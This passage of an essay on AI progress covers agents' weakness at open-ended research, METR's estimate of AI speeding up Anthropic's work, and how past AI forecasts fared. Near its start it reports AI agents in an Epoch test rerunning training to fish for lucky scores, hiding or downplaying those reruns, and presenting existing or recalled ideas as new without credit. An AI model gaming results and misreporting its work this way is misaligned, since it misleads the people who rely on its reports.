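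Judged generously, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain. But it made training much slower, and at equal training time it achieved only 15 percent. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Kirgis and colleagues note that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so this result may understate what Anthropic's technology can do.

Both models' write-ups were misleading. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave a useless method more chances to score well by luck. If such a method's score varies randomly between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above its true average. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model), but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention its reruns at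 all. Both write-ups also made existing ideas look new.

Such cheating is a practical problem as well as an ethical one, since a manager who has to check every result saves less time. Kirgis and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant cheating. Their agents reported negative results even though positive ones would have made better papers. Epoch's agents had a number to raise, which may have encouraged the reruns.

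Newer models did better, but they had an unfair advantage. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, which it had probably encountered in training, and did not mention where the idea came from. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Even when Epoch gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, the model didn't match the original result. So implementing an idea was difficult even for models that didn't have to come up with it.

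Epoch's result complicates the division between verifiable and open-ended tasks. The agents could measure their progress, unlike someone trying to write an interesting paper, and they still failed. They could use a score to tell whether an idea had worked, but they still had to think of the next one. Each attempt also used expensive computing time, so the expense of checking an idea may matter as much as whether it can be checked at all.

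Epoch has also tested the newest public models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met the standard Epoch sets for an employee, including the two at the top of its capabilities index. However, Owen and Bye stress that recent models do far better on research tasks than those of a year ago would have.

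### Todd's case against a lasting limit

The writer Benjamin Todd thinks people confuse AI being worse at something with AI not improving at it. Todd estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to verify, and expects four more years of current trends to produce superhuman performance on many of them.

Todd argues in part that verifiability is a matter of degree. Ordinary training methods still work when grading is slow or noisy, but they need more time and money. Models also apply some of what they learn from checkable tasks to other work. A more efficient learning method could speed everything up, and Todd thinks the search for one is probably a verifiable task itself, because researchers can measure whether a new method trains a better model.

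Todd's other evidence is a collection of benchmarks and market data:

| Measure | What it tests | Result Todd reports |
|---|---|---|
| LMCA | Whether a model scores arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety as experts do | Steady gains over three years; on trend to match experts in early 2028 |
| TastEval | Whether a model designs AI experiments that reach a result with less computing | Faster progress since about the start of 2026 |
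| Harvey LAB | Realistic legal jobs for agents | From none completed in March 2026 to about 16 percent in November |
| Book sales | Revenue from books that are more than a quarter AI-written | From almost nothing in 2023 to about 10 percent of revenue |

LMCA is the most useful of these for the dispute, because no program can check whether a philosophical argument is good. It covers more than a thousand arguments, so its results are less sensitive to a few odd cases than those of the two CRUX projects. But a model that scores other people's arguments accurately may still be poor at producing its own. The CRUX agents had this problem, since their AI reviewers noticed faults that the agents then failed to fix.

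TastEval measures something closer to the skill that the CRUX agents lacked. But it measures taste by giving the model a defined goal and counting the computing it uses, so it doesn't test how well the model chooses a goal. That choice matters because a researcher who designs excellent experiments can still spend years on a question that nobody needed to answer.

The legal scores have risen fast from a very low base, but the best model still fails about five jobs in six. The book figures are weaker evidence of ability, because they depend on price, marketing and the number of titles published as well as quality. A person may also have written most of a book that counts as AI-generated.

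Todd's claim that progress is rapid wherever we look has a more general weakness. Drawing a trend requires scoring the work, so the work that is hardest to measure will be missing from the graph. Work that is easy to score is also easier to train AI to do. But if skeptics reclassified a task as verifiable every time AI improved at it, their claim about open-ended work could never be wrong. A fair test has to name the open-ended tasks in advance.

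Todd concedes that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average. This matters for forecasts of automated research, which needs at least two of the three. It makes the estimate of a couple of years less secure, though it doesn't imply a permanent limit.

### Is mathematics a preview of AI research?

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) argues that AI research may not need much of what agents lack. Patel expects AI to match the best human researchers in the field within a couple of years, and possibly within months. A major reason is this year's run of mathematical results.

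The philosopher Toby Ord objected that AI systems, though increasingly able to prove theorems, show very little sign of asking powerful questions or founding new fields. Patel replies that the systems solved famous problems without those abilities. Mathematicians care about concepts and understanding, so settling many conjectures gives them only part of what they want. AI companies, however, mostly want models that train more cheaply or perform better, and will gladly use a method that nobody fully understands.

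Patel's example is the transformer, a network design published in 2017 that underlies modern language models. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas believes people could have invented it two years earlier, because others had already identified "attention", a way for a network to relate distant parts of a text, as useful. If so, the invention mainly required combining known ideas and continuing to try, which current AI is very good at.

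Some parts of AI research already fit this description. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic regularly asks its new models to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, while Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times as fast in April 2026. An agent can measure the code's speed after every change, and a gain is useful even if it involves no deep idea.

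A computer can verify a proof with little computation, but testing a new training method means training a model. A method may also help a small model and do nothing for a large one, so the decisive test is on a large model, which can be extremely expensive to train. Researchers therefore need judgment to choose the few ideas worth testing at large scale. The transformer looks like an obvious combination of earlier ideas partly because we know it worked. A researcher in 2015 would have seen many other combinations that looked just as promising.

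Epoch's test required roughly the kind of invention Patel has in mind, and the agents failed. This counts against the view that success in mathematics carries over automatically. It is weaker evidence against Patel's forecast, because an AI company can use far more than 3,000 GPU-hours and has stronger models than the two Epoch tested. Kirgis and colleagues also admit that they don't know how much of AI development depends on open-ended research and how much consists of improving well-defined scores.

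### METR's investigation at Anthropic

Even if agents can't yet do research alone, they may help people do it faster. METR investigated this at Anthropic between August 12 and October 29, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR committed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free use of its models.

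METR's main public measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's scores on it have risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

The estimate depends on the method of analysis. Reasonable alternatives gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers reduced the figure to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals. Overall, METR judged that the pace of progress had about doubled, but it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

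METR attributed perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. On a simple reading, that means progress, now 1.9 times as fast as before, would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI's help. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It was much less sure of the 80 percent figure, and thought other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.

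Outsiders can't check most of the key evidence, which Anthropic redacted to avoid helping other developers. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts and details of bottlenecks. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it all might not have settled the matter. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion.

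Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that someone looking only at released models could argue that Anthropic made one jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise progressed at its usual rate. Scores for unreleased models make that argument harder to maintain, which helps explain why METR's access was valuable despite the redactions.

The result may already meet a warning threshold that Anthropic set for itself. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, thinks Anthropic has crossed this threshold. The central estimate reasonably supports that view, but the range is 1.1 to 2.9, so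 the true figure could be well below the threshold.

METR's findings are compatible with the CRUX and Epoch results. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers saw "signs of life". METR measures progress on well-specified tasks, so its measure can't show whether models improved as fast at open-ended ones.

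AI can speed up a laboratory a great deal while leaving the open-ended work to people. Suppose 60 percent of research time goes to checkable tasks, and AI makes these ten times faster. The research then takes 46 percent of the original time (0.4 + 0.06), so the laboratory works about 2.2 times as fast. Even if AI did the checkable tasks instantly, the laboratory would be only 2.5 times as fast, unless AI also helped with the rest. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic withheld the details that others would need to assess this.

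### A gap in level or in rate?

Kapoor and colleagues' growing chasm and Todd's steady lag of about two years can both be accurate descriptions of the same data. Imagine that AI can complete checkable tasks that take a person 64 hours and open-ended tasks that take one hour, and that the first figure doubles every four months. The table shows what happens after a year if open-ended ability doubles equally fast, or only half as often:

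| | Now | After a year, equal rates | After a year, half the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable tasks | 64 hours | 512 hours | 512 hours |
| Open-ended tasks | 1 hour | 8 hours | 2.8 hours |
| Difference | 63 hours | 504 hours | 509 hours |
| Time by which open-ended ability lags | 24 months | 24 months | 30 months |

The gap in hours grows about eightfold in both cases, so only the lag shows that open-ended ability is improving more slowly in the last column. A widening gap in hours is therefore compatible with Todd's forecast, but a lengthening lag would be strong evidence against it.

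There is good evidence that AI agents are weaker at open-ended work. CRUX's agents did the engineering but not the research, and Epoch's agents could run experiments but not invent a competitive method. Neither test shows how fast agents are improving, because each covers only one short period. Epoch's newer models can't provide a fair second result because they had probably seen the answer.

The little evidence on rates of progress suggests that AI is getting better at open-ended work. LMCA scores have risen steadily, and models also improved on METR's judgment tasks over a year. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude's success on Anthropic's least-specified coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 percent in May 2026. That last figure is less persuasive than it looks, because a language model seems to have graded the sessions. AI may well be improving more slowly at open-ended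 work than at checkable work, as Todd partly concedes, but nobody has measured the difference well, and there is no good evidence that progress on open-ended work has stopped.

Researchers could measure the difference by giving the same new questions to several generations of models at once. An unpublished paper is new to all of them, so a single round of testing could show a trend without years of waiting. Graders should not know which model wrote each answer, and some answers should come from people working under the same limits. The human answers would help convert the grades into a scale that also works for checkable tasks, such as how long a skilled researcher would need to do equally good work.

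CRUX plans to repeat its tests with newer models and more papers, which would be a start. Epoch AI has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated from 0 to 5 how far current AI automates each. If different raters repeated the ratings every few months, the results could show whether AI's ability to choose what to study is catching up with its ability to write the code, or falling further behind.

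## Whose predictions have held up?

Since 2022, people who expected AI to improve quickly have forecast its abilities better than most skeptics, although many of them predicted dates that were too early. Forecasts of sudden effects on society have been less accurate.

Famous predictions are a biased sample, because people remember the ones that turned out very right or very wrong. Sets of forecasts recorded in advance and later graded in full are better evidence. Famous predictions like Hinton's about radiologists are still worth scoring because they shaped the debate, but a single memorable failure is weak evidence about a whole camp.

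### Skeptical forecasts about capabilities

The best-known skeptical forecast is the title of Marcus's 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers. The forecast gives no date or test, so nobody can score it exactly, but it is hard to reconcile with the progress since then, which is partly why the essay is famous. Williams lists confident predictions of this kind among the claims that responsible skeptics avoid.

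Marcus has a partial defense, having long wanted to combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning. Marcus points out that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis relied on Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, and on a library of mathematics that people spent years writing. Marcus also says that a 2024 prediction, that such checking would help mathematics more than other fields, has come true. The evidence on open-ended work supports that prediction, but the prediction is much narrower than the claim in the 2022 title.

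Marcus's main bet is still open. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, which he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, published in December 2024, lists ten tasks. Brundage bet that AI would be able to do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. If he loses, he will give $20,000 to charity, and if he wins, Marcus will give $2,000. At those odds, Brundage needs about a 91 percent chance of winning to break even on average. Three of the tasks are writing Pulitzer-caliber books, writing Oscar-caliber screenplays and making Nobel-caliber discoveries, all with little or no human help. Marcus would win if AI failed at only those three.

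Marcus also predicted that no single system would manage more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. Taylor grades that prediction as correct in *2025 in AI predictions*. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) had earlier offered Musk a wager on the future of AI, but that was only an offer, so it doesn't count for either side.

A 2022 tournament is a fairer test, because its organizers fixed the questions before anyone knew the answers. It brought together 169 subject experts and superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate prediction. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers are now known. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened on the four AI benchmarks:

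| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Both groups expected much slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off every time. However, both overestimated progress in green technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air. These technologies require large physical plants, so the errors fit the view that deployment is slower than laboratory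 progress, but two questions are very little evidence.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, co-founder of iRobot and skeptic of AI hype, published a list of dated predictions on January 1, 2018, and promised to score it publicly every year until 2050. The list covers self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight. Because it is fixed, Brooks can't quietly drop the failures. But many of the predictions are that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year, which is correct as long as it doesn't happen sooner. A correct prediction of this kind can show that enthusiasts were premature, as Brin was about self-driving cars, but not that Brooks knows when a technology will arrive.

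### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Even people who expected fast AI progress underestimated some of it in 2026. On January 14, Cotra predicted that by the end of the year the best AI system would have a 50 percent time horizon of 24 hours on METR's software tasks, and gave an 80 percent chance that it would be below about 40 hours. The best model measured at that point had a horizon of about five hours. By early March, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra raised the forecast to more than 100 hours.

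AI models had not yet passed the January figure when Cotra abandoned it, but ten months of progress remained. A time horizon of twelve hours in February would grow to about 80 hours by December if it doubled every 3.6 months, the rate METR later estimated. That is well above Cotra's first forecast and somewhat below the second, though estimates this high are very uncertain.

Cotra also made ten less technical predictions, two in each of five categories. One task in each pair had an 80 percent chance of being within AI's abilities by the end of the year, in Cotra's view, and the other had a 20 percent chance. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives Cotra's grades as of mid-August:

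| Category | The 80 percent task | The 20 percent task |
|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | Play Slay the Spire 2 like a top player with 50 hours' practice: not done |
| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party: unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests: far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film: close | Make a festival-standard film of over ten minutes: not done |
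| Designing games | Make a simple two-hour story game: probably done | Make a game that matches an admired one: not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad: done | Write a paper for a top journal: ambiguous |

Cotra's probabilities imply that AI should complete about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by the end of December. The August results were already close to that. Mathematics was well ahead of Cotra's expectations, while logistics was roughly on schedule. In a logistics task such as planning a wedding, caterers change their prices, guests don't reply, and no program can check the plan in advance. Cotra used AI models to help with the grading and notes that tasks chosen because they are easy to specify tend to favor AI.

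### The mathematical results of 2026

The year's largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. De Toffoli and Duede list the main results in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. In May, AI disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős that had been open for 80 years. In September, OpenAI released a proof that settled the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. OpenAI released hundreds more solutions in October, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on November 20.

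The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns how closely a known formula predicts the number of primes below any given number. If it is true, the error never grows much faster than the number's square root. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the formula is off by no more than about 1.1 million.

Levent Alpöge, the mathematician who worked with Claude, released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after four checks. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Lean's standard library. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the standard statement exactly, and several separately written programs checked the proof itself.

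Just before the announcement, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis around 2035, and as recently as July they had expected one in the 2040s. Mowshowitz (2026) cautions in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that many of them don't update their forecasts often, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier. In August, Howlett's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* correctly reported that Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis, but anyone who took that failure as a lasting limit turned out to be wrong within about three months.

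This result is especially good evidence because the example wasn't picked afterward. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's point that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign, whereas earlier successes might have been famous problems that happened to be easy for AI.

It doesn't show that AI could have found the proof alone. Alpöge describes combining two ideas in a simplified setting and steering Claude toward the right version of the real problem, but adds that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", so Claude did far more than check a person's argument. De Toffoli and Duede object that the AI proofs don't give people insight, which they think a proof should do. That is a reasonable complaint about what mathematics is for, but the forecasts were about when a proof would exist, so it doesn't make them more accurate.

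### Forecasts that came too soon

Enthusiasts have also made plenty of bad forecasts. Musk predicted in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which Taylor grades as mostly false. Another forecaster gave a 60 percent chance that one of OpenAI's "o-series" models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, though the forecast was off by only about nine months if other AI systems count. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, said that by 2026 AI could probably do any job on "the other side of a screen" better, faster and cheaper than a person, but OpenAI's agents still fail at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks its researchers give them.

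Most of the predictions about 2025 that Taylor graded overestimated AI. But Taylor picked them for convenience, and people who make striking short-term predictions tend to expect a lot from AI. Some of their forecasts for 2026 look much better. The AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser predicted that models would work on their own for full eight-hour days by the middle of the year, and by February Opus 4.6 was estimated to succeed half the time at tasks that take people 12 hours.

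The State of AI Report, an annual review of the industry, grades every forecast it makes. It counts 33 of its 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. The publishers grade their own work, but a complete list is more informative than a selection of successes.

### Forecasts about society

In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year scenario. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that a reader who missed the date might take the scenario for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the next four years. Narayanan and Kapoor call its predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but say its predictions about society were wrong even about the direction of change. Kokotajlo conceded this in a podcast with one of them.

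The scenario expected AI propaganda and censorship to help split the internet into separate ideological territories. According to the AI blog Second Thoughts, an author later admitted that AI propaganda "hasn't been as effective as feared". The forecaster understood the technology well but misjudged how people would respond to it. People still discuss the scenario because it was unusually successful, so it can't represent everyone who wrote about AI's future in 2021.

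Many people also expected deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI) to disrupt elections. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in September 2025 that this had not happened, citing their review of 78 election deepfakes. A review of known cases could miss fakes that were shared privately or never detected, and their judgment predates the 2026 American midterms. Still, enough deepfakes to change elections should have been hard to overlook. Narayanan and Kapoor also note that few observers had expected so many people to treat chatbots as companions, or some users to develop delusions that a flattering chatbot encouraged.

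In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. Taylor grades this as false "in the relevant sense", because counting lines is a poor measure of programming. AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, so the forecast looks premature rather than absurd. But anyone who took it to mean that programmers would soon be unnecessary was misled.

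AI's social effects sometimes arrive sooner than expected. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyzes a survey of forecasts for that year. Respondents expected the best model to score 88 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but it reached 81 percent. Yet they underestimated how much customers would spend, putting the leading AI companies' combined revenue too low by about half.

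Other revenue forecasts were too high. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* sketched AI revenue reaching a rate of about $100 billion a year by mid-2026. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* found that actual revenue was well behind, at about $60 billion on the most generous estimate. It grades his forecast of general intelligence by 2027 as "open".

### How accurate was *AI 2027*?

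*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described AI research being rapidly automated, leading to superintelligence during 2027. Not every detail was a serious forecast. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the team tried to choose the most likely course for the main points, such as timing and government involvement, and then had to fill in many specifics.

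The AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule, including one that AI agents would be impressive but unreliable and would struggle to find wide use. Measurable progress ran at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, or 75 percent if each prediction counts equally, because seven of the fifteen measurable predictions concerned computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put the pace at 70 to 90 percent in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

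Three of the scenario's markers for the end of 2026 are now roughly checkable:

| Marker | Closest evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The leading company's revenue reaches $55 billion a year | Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, times four, is $68 billion | Met |
| AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast | METR's findings at Anthropic imply that AI makes overall progress about 1.7 times as fast | Met, if METR is right |
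| An 80 percent time horizon of about three working weeks | Epoch's index implied 26.7 hours for the best public models in September | Probably missed |

The second row compares slightly different things. Overall progress also depends on computing power, so AI must speed up software research by more than 1.7 times to speed up overall progress by 1.7 times. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this puts reality five months ahead of the scenario. The third marker's three working weeks equal 120 hours. Another doubling since September would bring the best public models to only about 53 hours, though unreleased models may do better.

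The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved a great deal. Its milestone for automated coding is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone was late 2029. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that it had moved to mid-2028 by April. In August his median was November 2027, compared with January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland.

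In November the whole team forecast that an even harder milestone, a superhuman AI researcher, would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. METR's report was the largest single reason. Three months earlier, even the team's most aggressive model had put the chance of an acceleration as large as METR's findings implied below 4 percent. Changing the forecast after such a surprise is sensible, but a model that missed it so badly is weak support for a precise new date. Lifland and colleagues couldn't say with confidence why the model had failed.

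Outside forecasters from FutureSearch studied the team's models before publication and predicted slower progress, with delays from research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention. The team moved toward that view during 2025, then away from it in early 2026. In its retrospective, FutureSearch says many of the scenario's specific predictions now look "scarily close" to reality.

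### Current forecasts

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts and superforecasters when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens before 2100. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. The milestone is demanding because a single occupation where people still did better would delay it. The panel answered before METR's report and the mathematical results of the autumn.

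The *AI 2027* team now gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The panel's milestone is similar enough that the two forecasts really do differ by about two decades. Patel's new date for superintelligence, 2030, is much closer to the team's. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 slightly below 50 percent, and says that many people who recently shortened their forecasts should have done so months earlier.

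In an earlier forecast quoted by Taylor, the institute's experts expected AI to assist with 18 percent of work hours by 2030, up from 2 percent. The St. Louis Fed's figure for spring 2026 was 6.3 percent. That figure would reach about 12 percent by the end of 2030 if it kept rising by the same number of points each year, and about 19 percent if it kept growing by the same percentage. The two surveys may define AI-assisted work differently, so only a large miss would be informative.

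### How much should a good record count?

In the 2022 tournament, the experts gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. Someone who had trusted the two groups equally on AI should therefore have favored the experts by roughly 3.7 to 1 after it happened. Multiplying in the ratios for the other three benchmarks would raise this to about 65 to 1 if the four results were independent. But unexpectedly fast progress in language models probably explains all of them, so the true figure is likely to be much closer to 3.7 to 1.

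This advantage didn't extend to other subjects. The experts' optimism helped their accuracy on AI but hurt it on green technology, and the two groups' overall accuracy was nearly identical. The Forecasting Research Institute also found no significant correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risks to humanity. Kokotajlo's record is therefore a good reason to take his forecasts of AI capabilities seriously, but a much weaker reason to accept his forecasts of how society will respond.

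Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat two simple rules: assume that nothing will change, or assume that the current trend will continue. The second rule supports both sides of the dispute over AI, because it predicts rapid gains on tasks a computer can check and a slow rise in the share of working hours in which people use AI. It can't predict whether faster AI research will eventually speed up the rise in use.

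## Does slow adoption show that general intelligence is far off?

Slow adoption is good evidence that today's AI can't replace most workers, but weak evidence about how long this will remain true. People who cite it against early dates for general intelligence usually have an argument like this in mind:

1. Firms would adopt general intelligence quickly.
2. Firms are adopting today's AI slowly.
3. So today's AI isn't general intelligence.
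4. So general intelligence is far off.

The argument is older than ChatGPT. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Kokotajlo described people telling him that AI able to transform the economy must be at least five years away, because otherwise it would already be having massive economic effects. He replied that economic growth lags behind the abilities that cause it.

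Whether adoption is slow depends on the measure, and people mainly disagree about whether firms would adopt general intelligence quickly. But few dispute that today's AI falls short of it. Amodei told the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that he didn't believe AI was basically at general intelligence yet, and that everyone in Washington would know if a data center held the equivalent of a "country of geniuses".

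The last step of the argument is the weakest. AI's current limitations don't show how far off general intelligence is without an estimate of how fast AI is improving.

### Why Narayanan and Kapoor don't need the argument

Narayanan and Kapoor think firms would be slow to adopt even general intelligence. On their view, slow adoption is therefore little evidence of whether AI is weak or strong.

After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Read wrote in *A.I. as normal technology (derogatory)* that events were increasingly confirming Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. He used GPT-5 as his example. Rumors had described it as general intelligence or a big step toward it, but he found it to be "a pretty normal upgrade".

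Narayanan and Kapoor warned against this reading. They wrote that neither disappointment with a new model nor a breakthrough the next day should change how sympathetic anyone is to their view. They also questioned how good people's evidence could be if one product update changed their expectations for the whole technology.

The warning also weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's own argument. If AI lacks abilities that most jobs require, firms will be slow to adopt it even where no law or habit stands in the way. Slow adoption so far is therefore weak evidence for the obstacles they describe, because nobody can observe how long employers take to let AI do a job until it is able to do it. They partly recognize this. They plan to track when agents become capable enough to transform particular fields, and they say that reaching those thresholds will test their claims about obstacles much more severely.

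Rapid sign-ups don't show that general intelligence is close either. Enthusiasts often point out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of those users were curious early adopters, and that a year later ChatGPT apparently had only 200 million.

### Patel's argument from hiring

Patel made the best case in 2025 for reading slow adoption as a sign of missing abilities. In a June essay, Patel (2025) argued that large companies were failing to transform their work because language models lacked continual learning, the ability to learn on the job, and not because managers were stodgy. A new employee improves over months by noticing mistakes and finding out what the employer likes. A model may pick up some of this during a session but then loses whatever isn't saved in written notes.

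Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and writing instructions for the next one. No student would learn to play this way, however good the instructions became.

Patel drew partly on personal experience, having spent more than a hundred hours building AI tools to do jobs for the podcast such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. The models did these jobs about half as well as Patel wanted, so Patel kept hiring people. This is only one user's experience, but it is more informative than most because the usual obstacles to adoption were absent. Patel was keen to use AI and didn't need permission from a regulator or a purchasing department.

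In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel turned this into a general argument. Firms hire people all the time, even though hiring is slow and employers often can't tell who will be good. An AI system with a person's abilities should be easier to hire than a person. It could read all of a company's messages and documents in minutes, and a company that liked one copy could start a thousand more. Patel cited the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who argued that general intelligence could join the economy right away, as skilled immigrants do. Patel concluded that people who blamed slow diffusion were making excuses for abilities that AI systems lacked.

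Patel also argued that if AI could do what knowledge workers do, firms would spend trillions of dollars a year on it, and that AI companies' revenue was 10,000 times smaller than this. That was an exaggeration even then. Patel later put the world's wages at more than $50 trillion, and a ten-thousandth of that is $5 billion, about half the revenue Amodei says Anthropic alone reached in 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI together now earn about $120 billion a year, so the gap is roughly 400-fold. Even this overstates how far AI is from matching people, because AI companies usually charge much less than a person would for the same work.

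#### Replies to Patel

Amodei replied on the podcast that real obstacles can slow the spread of even a product that works. A programmer at a large company can set up Claude Code as easily as one at a start-up, but large companies adopt it many months later because their lawyers and security staff have to approve it and executives have to explain the expense to the managers below them. Large companies and start-ups buy the same product, so its limitations can't easily explain the difference. This is a good argument even though Amodei sells the product. But it explains a delay of months, not decades, and he expects AI to spread much faster than any earlier technology.

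The comparison with immigrants also supports Patel's argument less than it seems to. Laws and workplaces are already set up for human workers, who can hold a license, sign a contract and take the blame for a mistake. Even so, some immigrants have to wait, such as doctors trained abroad, who often have to repeat years of training before they can practice in the United States. Patel's argument is most convincing for ordinary office work, where few such rules apply.

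It is also unclear how much of the problem is AI's difficulty learning on the job. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to the June essay that other problems, such as agents becoming confused, held AI back in most useful tasks. He thought some extra training on Patel's own examples would probably solve the podcast tasks, but nobody had turned this into an easy-to-use feature. If so, Patel lacked a convenient product, and the slow uptake was weak evidence of what the underlying models could learn.

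Amodei added that users of coding agents rarely complain about the agents' lack of experience at the company, because an agent can read the company's existing code. Patel answered that few other jobs have so much of the necessary knowledge written down. That seems right, and it is a reason not to treat programming as typical.

Patel's argument still shows that real workplaces can expose gaps that tests miss. Patel admitted that if he had seen the 2025 model Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been completely certain that it could automate half of knowledge work. It couldn't, and he learned this from the small demand for AI labor rather than from a benchmark.

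### What Patel believes now

Patel has conceded little about today's AI since then. In November 2026, Patel still thought that models were less productive because they lacked basic learning abilities, and that they were worse than people at almost everything. Patel called the idea that GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work "totally wrong", and thought it couldn't replace Patel's own video editor even though it could solve a Millennium Prize problem.

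Patel's dates have changed much more. In June 2025 Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032, and in December thought this might take another five to ten years. Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. This forecast assumes that AI research is narrow enough for AI to automate before it can do most other jobs. Patel expects automated research to match in one year the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6, which took about six years, and to produce systems as generally capable as people.

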